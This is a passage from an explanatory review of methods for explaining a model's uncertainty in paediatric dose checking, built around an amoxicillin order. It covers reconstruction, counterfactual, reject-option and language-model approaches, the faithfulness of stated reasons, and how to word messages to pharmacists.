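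The importance weights seem to help. egRUE correlated more strongly with error than unweighted RUE on lung cancer (0.688 against 0.589), colorectal cancer (0.602 against 0.542) and retinal scans (0.439 against 0.395). It takes about two thousandths of a second per case, so it would not delay a prescriber.

All these figures concern the size of the uncertainty. There is less evidence on whether egRUE attributes it to the right inputs. Wang and colleagues removed the inputs to which egRUE attributed the most uncertainty, retrained the colorectal model, and found that its performance held up better than when RUE chose the inputs. That suggests egRUE is better than RUE at finding inputs the model can do without. It doesn't show that those inputs caused the uncertainty in any particular case, since nobody knew the true causes. They also ran a small study with medical experts, but it concerned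 trust in the classification of blood cells, not doses.

### Unusual orders and wrong orders

A high reconstruction error means that an order is unlike the training data, but the order may still be correct. In a clinic that mostly treats sore throats, 800 mg of amoxicillin twice daily would be rare, and the decoder would rebuild it badly. If the child has an ear infection, that is still the dose the American guideline recommends. An order of 400 mg twice daily for the same infection would be only about half the guideline's dose, but the decoder would rebuild it almost perfectly because the clinic's prescribers order that amount every day. The decoder can also learn mistakes. If a hospital's prescribers had made the same dosing error hundreds of times, the decoder would rebuild those orders well too.

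Fan therefore lists reconstruction methods as candidates for measuring uncertainty about cases unlike the training data. The retinal results are consistent with this. egRUE scored 0.977 at separating familiar scans from scans of diseases absent from training, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.786 at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. Entropy scored 0.386 on the unseen diseases, worse than guessing, which means the model's predictions were generally more confident for those diseases than for familiar ones.

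A pharmacist would want both kinds of warning, labeled differently. If the warning is "Few past orders resemble this one," she should check a reference. The warning "The model assigns about equal probability to approval and refusal" could appear for a very common type of order that pharmacists disagree about.

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that egRUE limits the prediction error from above and below, but it assumes that every layer of the network is linear and reversible. Practical neural networks are rarely linear, and an encoder that compresses its inputs is not reversible because it discards information. If the proof held for real networks, it would largely remove the distinction, because the lower limit implies that a perfect prediction requires a perfect reconstruction. An unusual order could then never receive an exactly correct prediction.

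The upper limit also conflicts with the sensitivity property, because it involves dividing by the smallest importance weight, which is zero whenever the model ignores an input. A hospital should therefore measure how often high egRUE values coincide with wrong doses in its own data rather than rely on the theorem.

### The smallest change that would make the model certain

*Getting a CLUE* presents Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that looks for a similar case about which the model would be certain, instead of dividing up the uncertainty. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for the output to change. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that earning an extra $500 a month would have secured the loan.

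A naive search for such a change could find nonsense. The model might become certain about the amoxicillin order if the child weighed 36 kg at the age of three, or if the dose were negative. Antorán and colleagues avoid this with a second network, a generative model, which learns to produce realistic cases from a short code *z*. CLUE searches among the codes and minimises

L(z) = H(z) + d(z),

where H(z) is the prediction model's uncertainty about the case generated from *z*, and d(z) is the distance between that case and the original one. It starts from the code for the original order, generates a case, calculates both terms, and adjusts the code to reduce their sum. It repeats this up to 35 times.

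Suppose the amoxicillin order has an uncertainty of 0.9. Its distance from itself is zero, so the total is 0.9. Halving the dose might reduce the uncertainty to 0.1 but add a distance of 0.5, for a total of 0.6. CLUE would therefore select the halved dose and show that the model's uncertainty would fall if the dose were 400 mg instead of 800 mg.

That is more concrete than "dose: 92%", and it includes a direction. It is also more dangerous, because a busy prescriber could take it as advice to halve the dose. CLUE searches for an order with low model uncertainty, and the uncertainty may be low because 400 mg is a common dose. Following the suggestion would undertreat a child with an ear infection.

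If the model had the indication as an input, CLUE might find a different change, such as filling the empty field with "ear infection". It would be right to raise the indication with the prescriber, but only as a question, because the system would have inferred the diagnosis from the dose.

CLUE also gives only one change at a time, although several might work. *δ-CLUE* (2021) extends the method to produce a varied set of changes within a fixed distance of the original. For the amoxicillin order, the set might include a lower dose and an ear infection, and seeing both would discourage the prescriber from treating either as the answer. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises changes across many cases, which would suit a team auditing the model better than a pharmacist checking one order.

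CLUE's benchmark results are mixed. Antorán and colleagues used artificial data from a generator whose true uncertainty they could calculate, and scored each method on how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the case. CLUE was clearly best in four of ten comparisons and tied in another. It did well on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs each. On law school data with four inputs, a simpler method that replaces selected inputs with typical values did better. A dosing model would probably have far fewer inputs than an image, so CLUE's strongest results may not apply to it.

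Antorán and colleagues also tested CLUE on people. They showed graduate students in machine learning one case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then asked whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten students saw each version of the survey. They were right 82.22% of the time with CLUE's examples, 62.22% with examples that other people had chosen, 61.67% with random ones, and 52.78% with examples from a simple gradient method. CLUE evidently helped the students predict when the model would be uncertain, but they did not have to decide whether the model was right, and none of the cases was medical.

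The generative model can also distort the explanation. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak one, CLUE highlighted details that the generative model had failed to reproduce but that had nothing to do with the prediction model's uncertainty. egRUE needs no separate generative model, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage, but its decoder has a similar weakness. If the decoder reconstructs body weight poorly for every child, it will increase the share of uncertainty attributed to body weight on every order.

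### Why a classifier declined to answer

Some systems return no prediction when they are too uncertain. In machine learning this is called a reject option. In a dosing system, it would be the point at which deferral to a pharmacist begins. The rule is simple:

answer if r(x) ≥ θ; otherwise decline,

where r(x) measures certainty about case *x* and θ is a threshold that the designers choose.

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, explain refusals by a type of model that stores a few typical examples of each class and assigns a new case to the class of the nearest one. They give two grounds for declining. The case may lie too close to the boundary between two classes, or it may be very different from everything in the training data. One of their certainty measures combines both:

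r(x) = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁),

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest typical example and d₂ is the distance to the nearest one from another class. If a borderline order has distances of 3 and 3.3 to typical approved and typical refused orders, *r* is 0.3/6.3, or 0.048. If a bizarre order has distances of 60 and 66, *r* is 6/126, which is also 0.048. The system would decline both with the same score, even though one is a close call and the other resembles nothing in the hospital's records.

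To explain a refusal, Artelt and colleagues find the smallest total change to the inputs that would raise *r* to the threshold. The changed case only has to be certain enough for an answer, whereas CLUE trades uncertainty against distance. In their example, a cancer test's refusal could be explained by a combination of blood values that is very unusual compared with earlier cases.

Unlike egRUE's evaluation, theirs used cases where the cause of the uncertainty was known. They added random noise to 30% of the inputs, kept the cases that the model declined because of the noise, and counted how many of the altered inputs the explanation identified. Their method found between 45% and 100% of them, depending on the data and the certainty measure. Comparing each declined case with the nearest accepted case in the training data found all of them, but only because the two cases typically differed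 in every input, or nearly every one, so the explanation listed almost everything. A message for a pharmacist has to be short, and a short list can leave out the true cause.

That method works only for one type of model, but *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) offers one for any classifier. The method generates many slightly altered versions of the declined case and records which ones the system accepts. It then fits a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to imitate those decisions. For the amoxicillin order, the tree might consist of one question, whether the dose is above 60 mg/kg/day. This tree only approximates the model's behaviour near one order and has no connection to a dosing reference, even though it looks like a written rule.

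On the same kind of test, it often missed the causes. The inputs the tree ranked as important included 18% to 58% of the altered ones, depending on the data and classifier. The smallest changes included 4% to 50%, partly because they usually involved only about one input when the noise had affected several. In one test on breast cancer data, the ranking found only 18% of the altered inputs, even though the tree matched the classifier's decision to decline in every case.

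Neither paper tested whether its explanations help people. Artelt and colleagues say in both that this would need a user study.

### What a prescriber would learn

The table shows what each approach might produce for the amoxicillin order. The figures for the learned models are invented, and none of those models has the indication as an input.

| Approach | Possible output | What it would tell the prescriber | How it could mislead |
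|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 88.9 mg/kg/day is above 45, and the indication is blank | Which limit the dose exceeds and what to add | The rule may be outdated or may not apply |
| egRUE | Dose per kg accounts for 92% of the uncertainty | Which input to look at first | It seems to account for all the doubt |
| CLUE | The model would be certain at 400 mg twice daily | Which similar order the model finds clear | It reads like a recommended dose |
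| Explained refusal | The system would have answered at 60 mg/kg/day or less | How far the order is from getting an answer | An answer is not an approval |

The written rule is clearly the best choice for this order. Ordinary software can check the label's limit and the blank field, so there is no need to estimate them with a neural network. A learned model is more useful for combinations that no reference covers, such as a dose that is normal for the child's weight but rare alongside the other drugs on the chart. In that case, an attribution such as "other medicines: 70%" would help the pharmacist decide what to check first.

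The two counterfactual approaches need particular care in a prescribing screen because they describe changes the prescriber can make. If the screen shows that the system would answer at 60 mg/kg/day, a hurried prescriber can type that smaller dose and carry on. The dose would satisfy the threshold, but it is too high for a sore throat according to the label and too low for an ear infection under the American guideline.

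## Getting a true reason from a language model

A language model can write its reason for doubt as an ordinary sentence. Given the amoxicillin order, it might write, "I cannot confirm this dose because the child's recorded weight is 14 months old." A nurse can act on that immediately, so she weighs the child and enters 20 kg. The system still can't confirm the dose, because the actual problem was the missing indication.

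The recorded weight really was 14 months old, but the sentence was wrong about the cause. A faithful explanation names what actually produced an output or the doubt about it, rather than a plausible story. A language model writes its explanations the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process makes them faithful.

### Three estimates of uncertainty

A designer has to measure a model's uncertainty before explaining it. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) groups the usual methods into three families, based on the model's token probabilities, the agreement among its repeated answers, and the confidence it states when asked.

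Tokens are the words and parts of words in which a model writes, and the model calculates a probability for every possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low values this way, so developers often use the geometric mean:

confidence = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_m) / m].

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

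Both figures depend on the wording as well as the meaning. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.31 to "The dose is appropriate", 0.31 to "This dose is fine" and 0.38 to "The dose is too high". The most likely sentence is "The dose is too high", but the two sentences that accept the dose have a combined probability of 0.62. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make a related point about diagnosis in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*: the probability of the next word is not the pre-test probability, which is how likely a disease is before any test result.

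The designer can avoid the wording problem by running the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. The confidence is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If 62 of 100 runs accept the dose, the confidence is 0.62 and the uncertainty is 0.38.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods. On school maths problems, using the small open model Llama 3 8B, repeated answers ranked a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one 89.1% of the time. Token probabilities did so 69.4% of the time and stated confidence 63.6%. The advantage over stated confidence was smaller for GPT-4o on factual questions, at 69.3% to 64.1%. The paper's results on a harder maths benchmark need checking, because two different models have stated-confidence figures that are identical to three decimal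 places.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but it is often far too high. Senoglu and colleagues tested a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, on difficult questions about medical images. It answered 23.8% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 66 percentage points on average. Their training method cut the gap to 18 points, but the trained model still gave correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones only 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance.

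None of these numbers includes a reason. A low probability for the word "appropriate" doesn't show which fact would have raised it. The 38 runs that gave a different answer count the same whether the model had trouble with the indication, the weight or the arithmetic. A designer can ask the model why it stated 62%, but its explanation would also need checking.

### Reading the disagreement

Repeating a question provides more than a count of each answer, because the model usually writes some reasoning in each run. Nan and colleagues give the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" In some runs, the model answered Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July. In others, it answered Robert Borden and noted that he served until July. The model had the facts, but its answers differed because the question didn't specify a part of the year.

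The method collects ten answers to each question and keeps the questions whose answers vary most. A second model then reads the ten answers and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. The prompt presents the answers as those of a fictional man called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

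Nan and colleagues tested these labels by clarifying each question and measuring the uncertainty again. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, Llama 3's uncertainty fell by 37.1% when the label was ambiguity and by 24.3% when it was a knowledge gap. Ambiguity should show the larger drop, but clarifying a question should do little for a model that lacks the fact. With GPT-3.5 on school science questions, the two reductions were similar, at 27.7% and 23.7%. Extra text seems to lower uncertainty whatever the cause, so this kind of test needs a control.

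The second model can also identify the missing knowledge. When Nan and colleagues searched the web for the concept it identified and added a passage about it, GPT-4o's accuracy on uncertain physics questions rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. A passage found by searching for the question itself might have helped too. Of the 40 uncertain questions they examined by hand, 23 still had wrong answers after the passage was added, mostly because of mistakes in logic or multi-step calculation.

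The method could work well on the amoxicillin order. Some runs would accept the dose "for an ear infection" and others would reject it as above 45 mg/kg/day, so the second model could infer that the indication was missing. But if all 100 runs assumed an ear infection, they would all accept the dose, and the second model would have no disagreement to learn from. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for deciding when a model should ask a question, addresses this problem by adding a separate judgement of whether the question is complete. It does so because answers can agree even when essential information is missing, and can disagree even when the question is answerable under reasonable assumptions.

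### ConfiDx and the unmet criterion

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, define uncertainty by written criteria instead of disagreement. They count a case as uncertain when the patient's notes don't meet a professional association's diagnostic criteria. They developed ConfiDx, a group of models that give a diagnosis, cite the evidence for it, assess whether the evidence is sufficient, and identify what is missing.

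The main dataset has 24,367 notes from a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. A group of language models marked the evidence for each diagnosis, and medical experts checked the work. The researchers then hid part of the evidence in half of the notes, so they knew what was missing. They used 17,057 of the notes to train four open models on the four tasks together.

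The table compares the models before and after training. The last two columns show results for six diseases left out of the training and for a second hospital system, in Minnesota.

| | Before training | ConfiDx, familiar diseases | ConfiDx, new diseases | ConfiDx, second hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised that evidence was missing | 0.057 at best | 0.594 to 0.658 | 0.471 on average | 0.497 on average |
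| Explained correctly what was missing | 0.017 on average | 0.214 to 0.245 | 0.142 to 0.187 | 0.162 on average |

The improvement is large, but identifying what evidence is missing remains much harder than noticing that some is missing. Even on familiar diseases, the best version explained the missing evidence correctly only about a quarter of the time.

False alarms would also be a problem in a hospital. The best recognition rate, 0.658, came with an F1 score of 0.709, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Half of the test notes were incomplete, so these figures imply that ConfiDx wrongly flagged about one complete note in five. If only 100 of 1,000 notes were incomplete, the same model would flag about 66 of those 100 and about 178 of the complete notes, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false.

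Zhou and colleagues also tested five commercial models on 20 published case reports. They gave the models the correct diagnosis and its criteria for each case, and asked whether the report had enough evidence to support that diagnosis. The commercial models scored between 0.45 and 0.65, and ConfiDx scored between 0.80 and 0.90. The comparison is small, and newer models have since replaced all five commercial ones.

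Clinicians working alone scored higher than ConfiDx on all four tasks in a separate set of 200 cases. When one group of clinicians used its output, their scores rose by 10.7% for recognising uncertainty and 26.3% for explaining it. These clinicians had given ConfiDx their own diagnoses first, so a system that gives its output before the clinician makes a diagnosis might have a different effect.

The preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025) gives the example of a patient with acute liver failure whose note lacked evidence for the criterion "No prior history of cirrhosis". An untrained Llama model diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis and marked the information as sufficient. The trained version gave the right diagnosis and named the missing criterion. Naming it was useful because the note could also have fitted a sudden worsening of existing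 cirrhosis, which needs different treatment.

Zhou and colleagues scored the explanations against the criteria rather than against whatever made the model uncertain. ConfiDx could name the missing cirrhosis history because the note lacked it, or because that criterion was often missing from training notes about liver failure, and the score would be the same. A true statement about a patient's notes is still useful to a clinician and may be all she needs for a dose check, but it is weaker evidence about why the model was uncertain.

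A hospital could build a dosing version by taking orders that pharmacists had verified and hiding the indication, the patient's weight or the drug's strength. Ordinary software can find a blank field, so the approach makes more sense for facts that clinicians record in free text.

### Naming a conflict between sources

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) present CLUE, a method for explaining uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence. It is unrelated to Antorán and colleagues' method of the same name. The model receives a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The entropy of its probabilities for these three verdicts measures its uncertainty.

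The next step finds pairs of phrases that the model links while reaching its verdict. A language model uses attention to weigh each token against the others. The method takes the part of the attention mechanism that matters most to the verdict and groups the tokens that this part connects strongly. A second model labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The method then adds the three most important pairs to the instructions for writing the explanation. One version also steers the model's attention towards those phrases as it writes.

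For a dose, the claim could be "88.9 mg/kg/day is appropriate for this child's ear infection", with the Finnish and American recommendations as evidence. The method might pair "40" with "80 to 90", label them as disagreeing, and produce an explanation that includes this conflict.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations were faithful by adding a random adjective or adverb to the input. Suppose that putting "recent" before "guideline" changes the entropy a great deal, while "printed" barely changes it. A faithful explanation should be likelier to mention "recent". They correlated the size of the change with whether the explanation mentioned the added word:

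r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × √[p(1 − p)],

where M₁ and M₀ are the average changes in entropy for words the explanation mentions and omits, s is the standard deviation of all the changes, and p is the share of added words that it mentions.

Ordinary prompting gave negative correlations in all six comparisons, from −0.028 to −0.130, so its explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. The steered version gave positive correlations, from 0.020 to 0.102. Four of the six were statistically significant, but even the largest correlation means that whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% of the variation in entropy. Sun and colleagues made unfaithful explanations slightly faithful, which is progress but not enough for a prescription screen.

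The explanations also covered at most 44% of the phrase pairs supplied to the model, and 20% to 83% of the pairs they mentioned had not been supplied.

Twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each ranking compared three explanations, two of them from the new method, so random ranking would have put one of the new explanations first about 66.7% of the time. The raters put one first 67.8% of the time for overall quality, which is barely above chance, and 73% of the time for helpfulness, a modest improvement on chance. They also slightly preferred the version without steering, although it was less faithful.

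Sun and colleagues limit their method to conflicting evidence and acknowledge that it doesn't cover insufficient evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge. It could apply to the disagreement between Finland and the United States, but not to the empty indication field.

### A test on the amoxicillin order

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is whether people find it coherent and understandable, and from its utility, which is whether it helps them do what they intended. The message about the old weight is plausible, but finding out whether it is faithful requires an experiment.

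*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test for medical reasoning that removes facts a model cites and checks whether its answer changes. A model's reason for doubt is often that a fact is missing, so the tester has to add the fact instead. She runs the amoxicillin order 100 times, then adds one missing fact, changes nothing else, and runs it again. She measures uncertainty as the share of runs whose answer differs from the most common one. All the figures below are invented.

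| Added to the order | Runs accepting the dose | Runs calling it too high | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 38 | 0.38 |
| A new weight of 20 kg | 64 | 36 | 0.36 |
| Indication: ear infection | 94 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Indication: strep throat | 5 | 95 | 0.05 |
| The family's preferred pharmacy | 63 | 37 | 0.37 |

Adding the indication removes most of the uncertainty, but adding a new weight removes almost none. With 100 runs, a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. So although the recorded weight is old, a message that gave its age as the reason for the doubt would be false.

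The other two rows test other explanations for the result. Naming a pharmacy adds text but no relevant information, so it is the control needed in light of Nan and colleagues' results. If it had cut the uncertainty to 0.10, the tester could not have attributed much of the reduction to the indication. In the strep throat row, the model becomes equally certain of the opposite verdict, which shows that it uses the content of the field. If it had accepted the dose for both conditions, it might have been responding only to the field being filled.

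*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, distinguishes faithful explanations from valid counterfactuals. A valid counterfactual is a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate, so the tester should only try changes that could be true of this child.

Low uncertainty doesn't show that the added fact is true. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced treatments in descriptions of clinical trials with invented words or toxic substances. Most models accepted the false evidence and answered confidently. If the tester types "ear infection" for a child with a sore throat, the uncertainty will probably still fall to 0.06. She must keep these test values out of the patient's record, and somebody still has to ask the prescriber.

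A fact can also matter without reducing the model's uncertainty. If a model has never learned the American guideline, telling it that the prescription is for an ear infection may leave it as uncertain as before, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the indication was irrelevant. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) warns that varied answers can reflect a model's knowledge rather than what the question leaves open. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that clarification reduced uncertainty for all the models tested, but some lacked the knowledge to use even a correct one. Supplying the guideline along with the indication would help the tester distinguish a missing indication from missing knowledge.

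Testing one fact at a time can give misleading results when either of two facts would be enough. Suppose the diagnosis field is blank and the visit note, which also names the diagnosis, hasn't loaded. Adding either one cuts the uncertainty by 0.32, and so does adding both, but summing the results of separate tests would give 0.64. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses a method from game theory that averages each item's effect over the possible combinations, which would give each of these facts 0.16. It is more useful to tell a pharmacist that either fact would settle the question than to report the two scores.

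The test also treats the model as a black box. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, says the same of its own method, which deletes text and checks whether the answer changes. Such a test shows that the indication affects the model's answers, but not how the model processes the indication or why it wrote a particular sentence. A model that gave the indication as its reason for questioning every doubtful order would be right about this one. To detect that pattern, the tester would need to try orders with other gaps and check that the stated reason changes with them.

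### Stated reasons and internal states

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* argues against skipping the experiment just because a model usually gives good answers. Its full title describes accuracy, consistency and consensus as misleading indicators of faithfulness. A model can correctly accept the amoxicillin dose in every run and still give a reason that played no part in its decision.

A model's stated reasoning may be least faithful when the model is uncertain, which is when a reason for doubt is most needed. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that final answers less faithful to the reasoning before them tended to be more uncertain, with correlations from 0.330 to 0.796 across all the models and datasets. Faithfulness over the whole chain of reasoning had no clear relation to answer uncertainty. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to judge a model's explanations by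 its performance on easy orders.

How decisive an answer sounds is also a poor guide to how consistently the model would repeat it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares the two. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on its measure, which the paper describes as only weak alignment.

Models have a mixed record of deciding when to ask for help. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* found that when models chose what to do from a prompt alone, their decisions to ask or abstain didn't match how much their own answers varied. When simply given questions to answer, models asked for clarification or abstained on 3% of them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed ambiguous instructions to place pieces, and they asked more questions when their stated beliefs were more spread out. But the spread only weakly predicted their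 mistakes. It was higher for wrong placements than for correct ones 55% to 66% of the time.

Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. For each token, a language model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) searches these numbers for four kinds of doubt: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

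They first compared hidden states for pairs of nearly identical prompts, where one prompt in each pair created a particular kind of doubt without naming it. When the doubt came from incomplete information, the difference between the hidden states pointed towards the words "cannot" and "unable". When it came from conflicting evidence, the difference pointed towards "controversial" and "contentious". The models therefore seem to represent missing and conflicting information differently.

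To measure each kind of doubt, Braun and colleagues choose words that express it and words that express the matching certainty. They work out which changes to the hidden state would make the model more likely to produce each word, then subtract the certainty direction from the doubt direction. This gives a direction for each kind of doubt, such as "incompleteness", and the more closely a hidden state points in that direction, the higher the reading.

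Adding one of the directions to the hidden states also made the models' answers more hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. Combined with token entropy, the readings ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones 71.1% of the time, against 67.3% for entropy alone. Answer length alone reached 68.6%, since long answers are more often wrong. But when the researchers compared answers of similar length, length fell to 52.4%, while their method lost only 1.8 points.

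This is the most promising evidence that a model's doubt is of a recognisable kind. But the benchmark scores measure whether an answer is wrong, not whether "incompleteness" is the right label for the doubt. To support the labels, Braun and colleagues rely mainly on examples and the steering experiments. In one example, a model answers a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia. The label is "incompleteness" where the answer notes that Shakespeare never specifies which hand Hamlet used, which makes sense. But the last label, on the word "her", is "general uncertainty", which is hard to interpret.

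Even a correct reading of "incompleteness" would be too broad for a pharmacist, because it could mean either a blank indication or a missing weight. A hospital also needs access to the model's hidden states, which open models allow but commercial services usually don't. Braun and colleagues advise against using the readings in place of independent verification.

### Logged checks and the model's account

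A dose-checking system can take its reasons from a log of what the software did. For the amoxicillin order, the log might contain these entries.

| Check | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Patient record | 18 kg, 14 months old |
| Indication | Order form | Empty |
| Label maximum | Amoxil label | Order is 88.9, maximum is 45 mg/kg/day |
| Dose for the indication | AAP guideline | Not run, no indication to look up |

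The last row shows that the software couldn't look up a dose because the indication field was empty. Nobody has to interpret a hidden state or run the order 100 times to find this cause. If an order counts as verified only when every check is complete, the empty field is one of the reasons the order isn't verified.

The log has to come from the software that ran the checks. If a language model writes "I checked the AAP guideline," that is another self-report and may be false. The log should also distinguish a source that didn't respond from one that responded but had no entry, because a technician can fix only the first. A fixed template is the safest way to turn the log into a message, since Sun and colleagues' models often added points that nobody had supplied.

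The argument for using the model's own account is that a log covers only the checks somebody thought to write. The prescriber may have typed "ear infection again, same antibiotic as in March" in the visit note. The log would correctly show an empty field, and the pharmacist would ask for information the prescriber had already given. Another note might mention a rash after the last antibiotic while the allergy list is blank. A language model that reads the notes could find both sentences, which a check of the structured fields would miss.

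The model is therefore useful for suggesting reasons, as long as something else confirms them. If it cites the visit note, the software can confirm that the note contains the cited sentence and show it to the pharmacist. If it cites an old weight measurement, the software can check the date and recalculate the dose. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a related system, FAITH, which compares medical answers with a database of linked medical facts and uses those facts to explain errors. Its explanations come from outside the model that wrote the answer, but they address why an answer is wrong rather than why the model was unsure.

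Logged reasons can be unfaithful too. Suppose the hospital holds any order on which the model's uncertainty exceeds 0.30, and its message gives the first gap in the log as the reason. The gap is real, but the model's uncertainty caused the hold and may be unrelated to the gap. The first gap in this log is the weight, so the pharmacist would get the same false reason as before. A designer can avoid this by using only the checks to decide whether an order is verified. If every check succeeds and the runs still give different answers, the system should report the disagreement and give its cause as unknown.

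## Writing the message for the clinician

Once the software has found the most important gap and this has been confirmed in its log, the next step is to write the pharmacist's message. It needs five parts: what the software checked, what it found, what it could not check and why, what would settle the question, and whether the order is on hold.

### A message for the amoxicillin order

The message could read:

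> I have not verified the dose of amoxicillin 800 mg twice daily, and the order is on hold. For a weight of 18 kg, recorded 14 months ago, the daily dose is 88.9 mg/kg, above the Amoxil label's range of 20 to 45 mg/kg (May 2024). I did not check the recommended dose for this child's condition because the order gives no indication. You can settle this by asking the prescriber what the amoxicillin is for and then entering the indication.

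The message is about 70 words long. The order's hold status comes first because some readers will read only one line. A pharmacist who doesn't know the order is on hold may leave it for later while the family waits at the counter. If she wrongly believes it is on hold, the medicine may go out before she has finished checking it.

The "Checked" line names the reference and its date because references change. A pharmacist who saw an early 2013 date beside the AAP guideline could suspect that the hospital still had the copy with the dosage error. This line should also state how long ago the patient was weighed, because that is a fact about the calculation. A separate warning about it would distract from the indication, which matters more.

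The "Found" line gives the dose and the range in the same unit. With only "above the usual range", the pharmacist would have to work out whether the dose was 2% over the limit or almost double it.

In the last line, the AI system asks one person to take one action, and the question is deliberately open. "Is this for an ear infection?" would be quicker to answer, but a hurried prescriber could tell from it which answer releases the order. If the message doesn't mention ear infections, though, a pharmacist who has never seen the high dose may assume it is a mistake and press the prescriber to halve it. A designer could add "Some conditions call for a higher dose" without naming the conditions.

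The message has to change once the prescriber answers. If the answer is acute otitis media, the indication is no longer the gap and the weight becomes one:

> I have not verified the dose of amoxicillin 800 mg twice daily for acute otitis media, and the order is on hold. At the last recorded weight of 18 kg, the dose is 88.9 mg/kg/day, which is within the AAP guideline's range of 80 to 90 (2013, corrected 2014). I have not checked the dose at the child's current weight because the last weight is 14 months old. Weighing the child would settle this. If the child now weighs more than 20 kg, the dose is below the range.

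The most likely error is now a slightly low dose, so whether a hold still makes sense is a separate decision. If the answer is strep throat, the check is complete for practical purposes and the "Not checked" line can be removed. The message should then report that the dose is above the label's range at any plausible weight and ask the prescriber to change it or give a reason.

Other causes need different wording in the last two lines. The table has four, based on examples from earlier sections.

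| Cause | Not checked, and why | To settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Two references disagree about ear infections | Which range applies, because the Finnish guideline gives 40 mg/kg/day and the American one 80 to 90 | Ask the senior pharmacist which one the hospital follows |
| "10 mL twice daily" with no strength | The dose in milligrams, because 10 mL could contain 400 mg or 800 mg | Ask the prescriber for the dose in milligrams |
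| The dosing database is down | The recommended dose, because the database did not respond at 10:40 | Look the dose up in the other copy |
| The model reads the order inconsistently | The dose, because three of five readings gave 800 mg per dose and two gave 800 mg per day; cause unknown | Read the original order |

The template that turns the log into a message should leave out any line with nothing to report, so that the reader doesn't learn to skip that line.

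### Four faulty versions

Small changes to the message can send the pharmacist somewhere else, or nowhere. The simplest faulty version is the score from the start of this example:

> 62% confidence.

It doesn't show her where to start checking. With many orders waiting, she may set her own cut-off, such as approving anything above 60%, and she would then approve this order.

A generic warning has words but no more content:

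> Caution: this dose may be inappropriate. Please review before dispensing.

The sentence is true of this order and of almost any other. A conscientious pharmacist would divide 1,600 by 18, look up the label, and notice the empty field. The software had already done all three, but the message left out the results. A less conscientious pharmacist would click "reviewed" without doing these checks.

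The next version is more informative, and looks more careful than the original:

> The system could not verify this dose. Possible reasons are that the dose is above range, the weight is out of date, the indication is missing, the units are unclear, the references conflict, the patient is unusual, the database is unavailable, or the model made an error.

The true reason is third in the list, so the pharmacist has to rule out the others or start with whichever is easiest to fix. If the child is in the building, the easiest is the weight, but fixing it will not settle the question. A list like this does more to protect the designer from being accused of omitting the cause than it does to help the reader.

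The last version is the most dangerous:

> Dose check complete. 88.9 mg/kg/day is within the recommended range of 80 to 90.

The arithmetic is right and the dose range is real, but the message relies on an unstated assumption that the child has an ear infection. The other faulty messages waste the pharmacist's time or fail to direct it, but this one removes her reason to ring the prescriber. She therefore dispenses the drug, and a child with a sore throat gets nearly twice the label's maximum dose.

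These are predictions about how a reasonable pharmacist would respond. No study among those discussed here has compared the five messages.

### What intensive-care staff asked for

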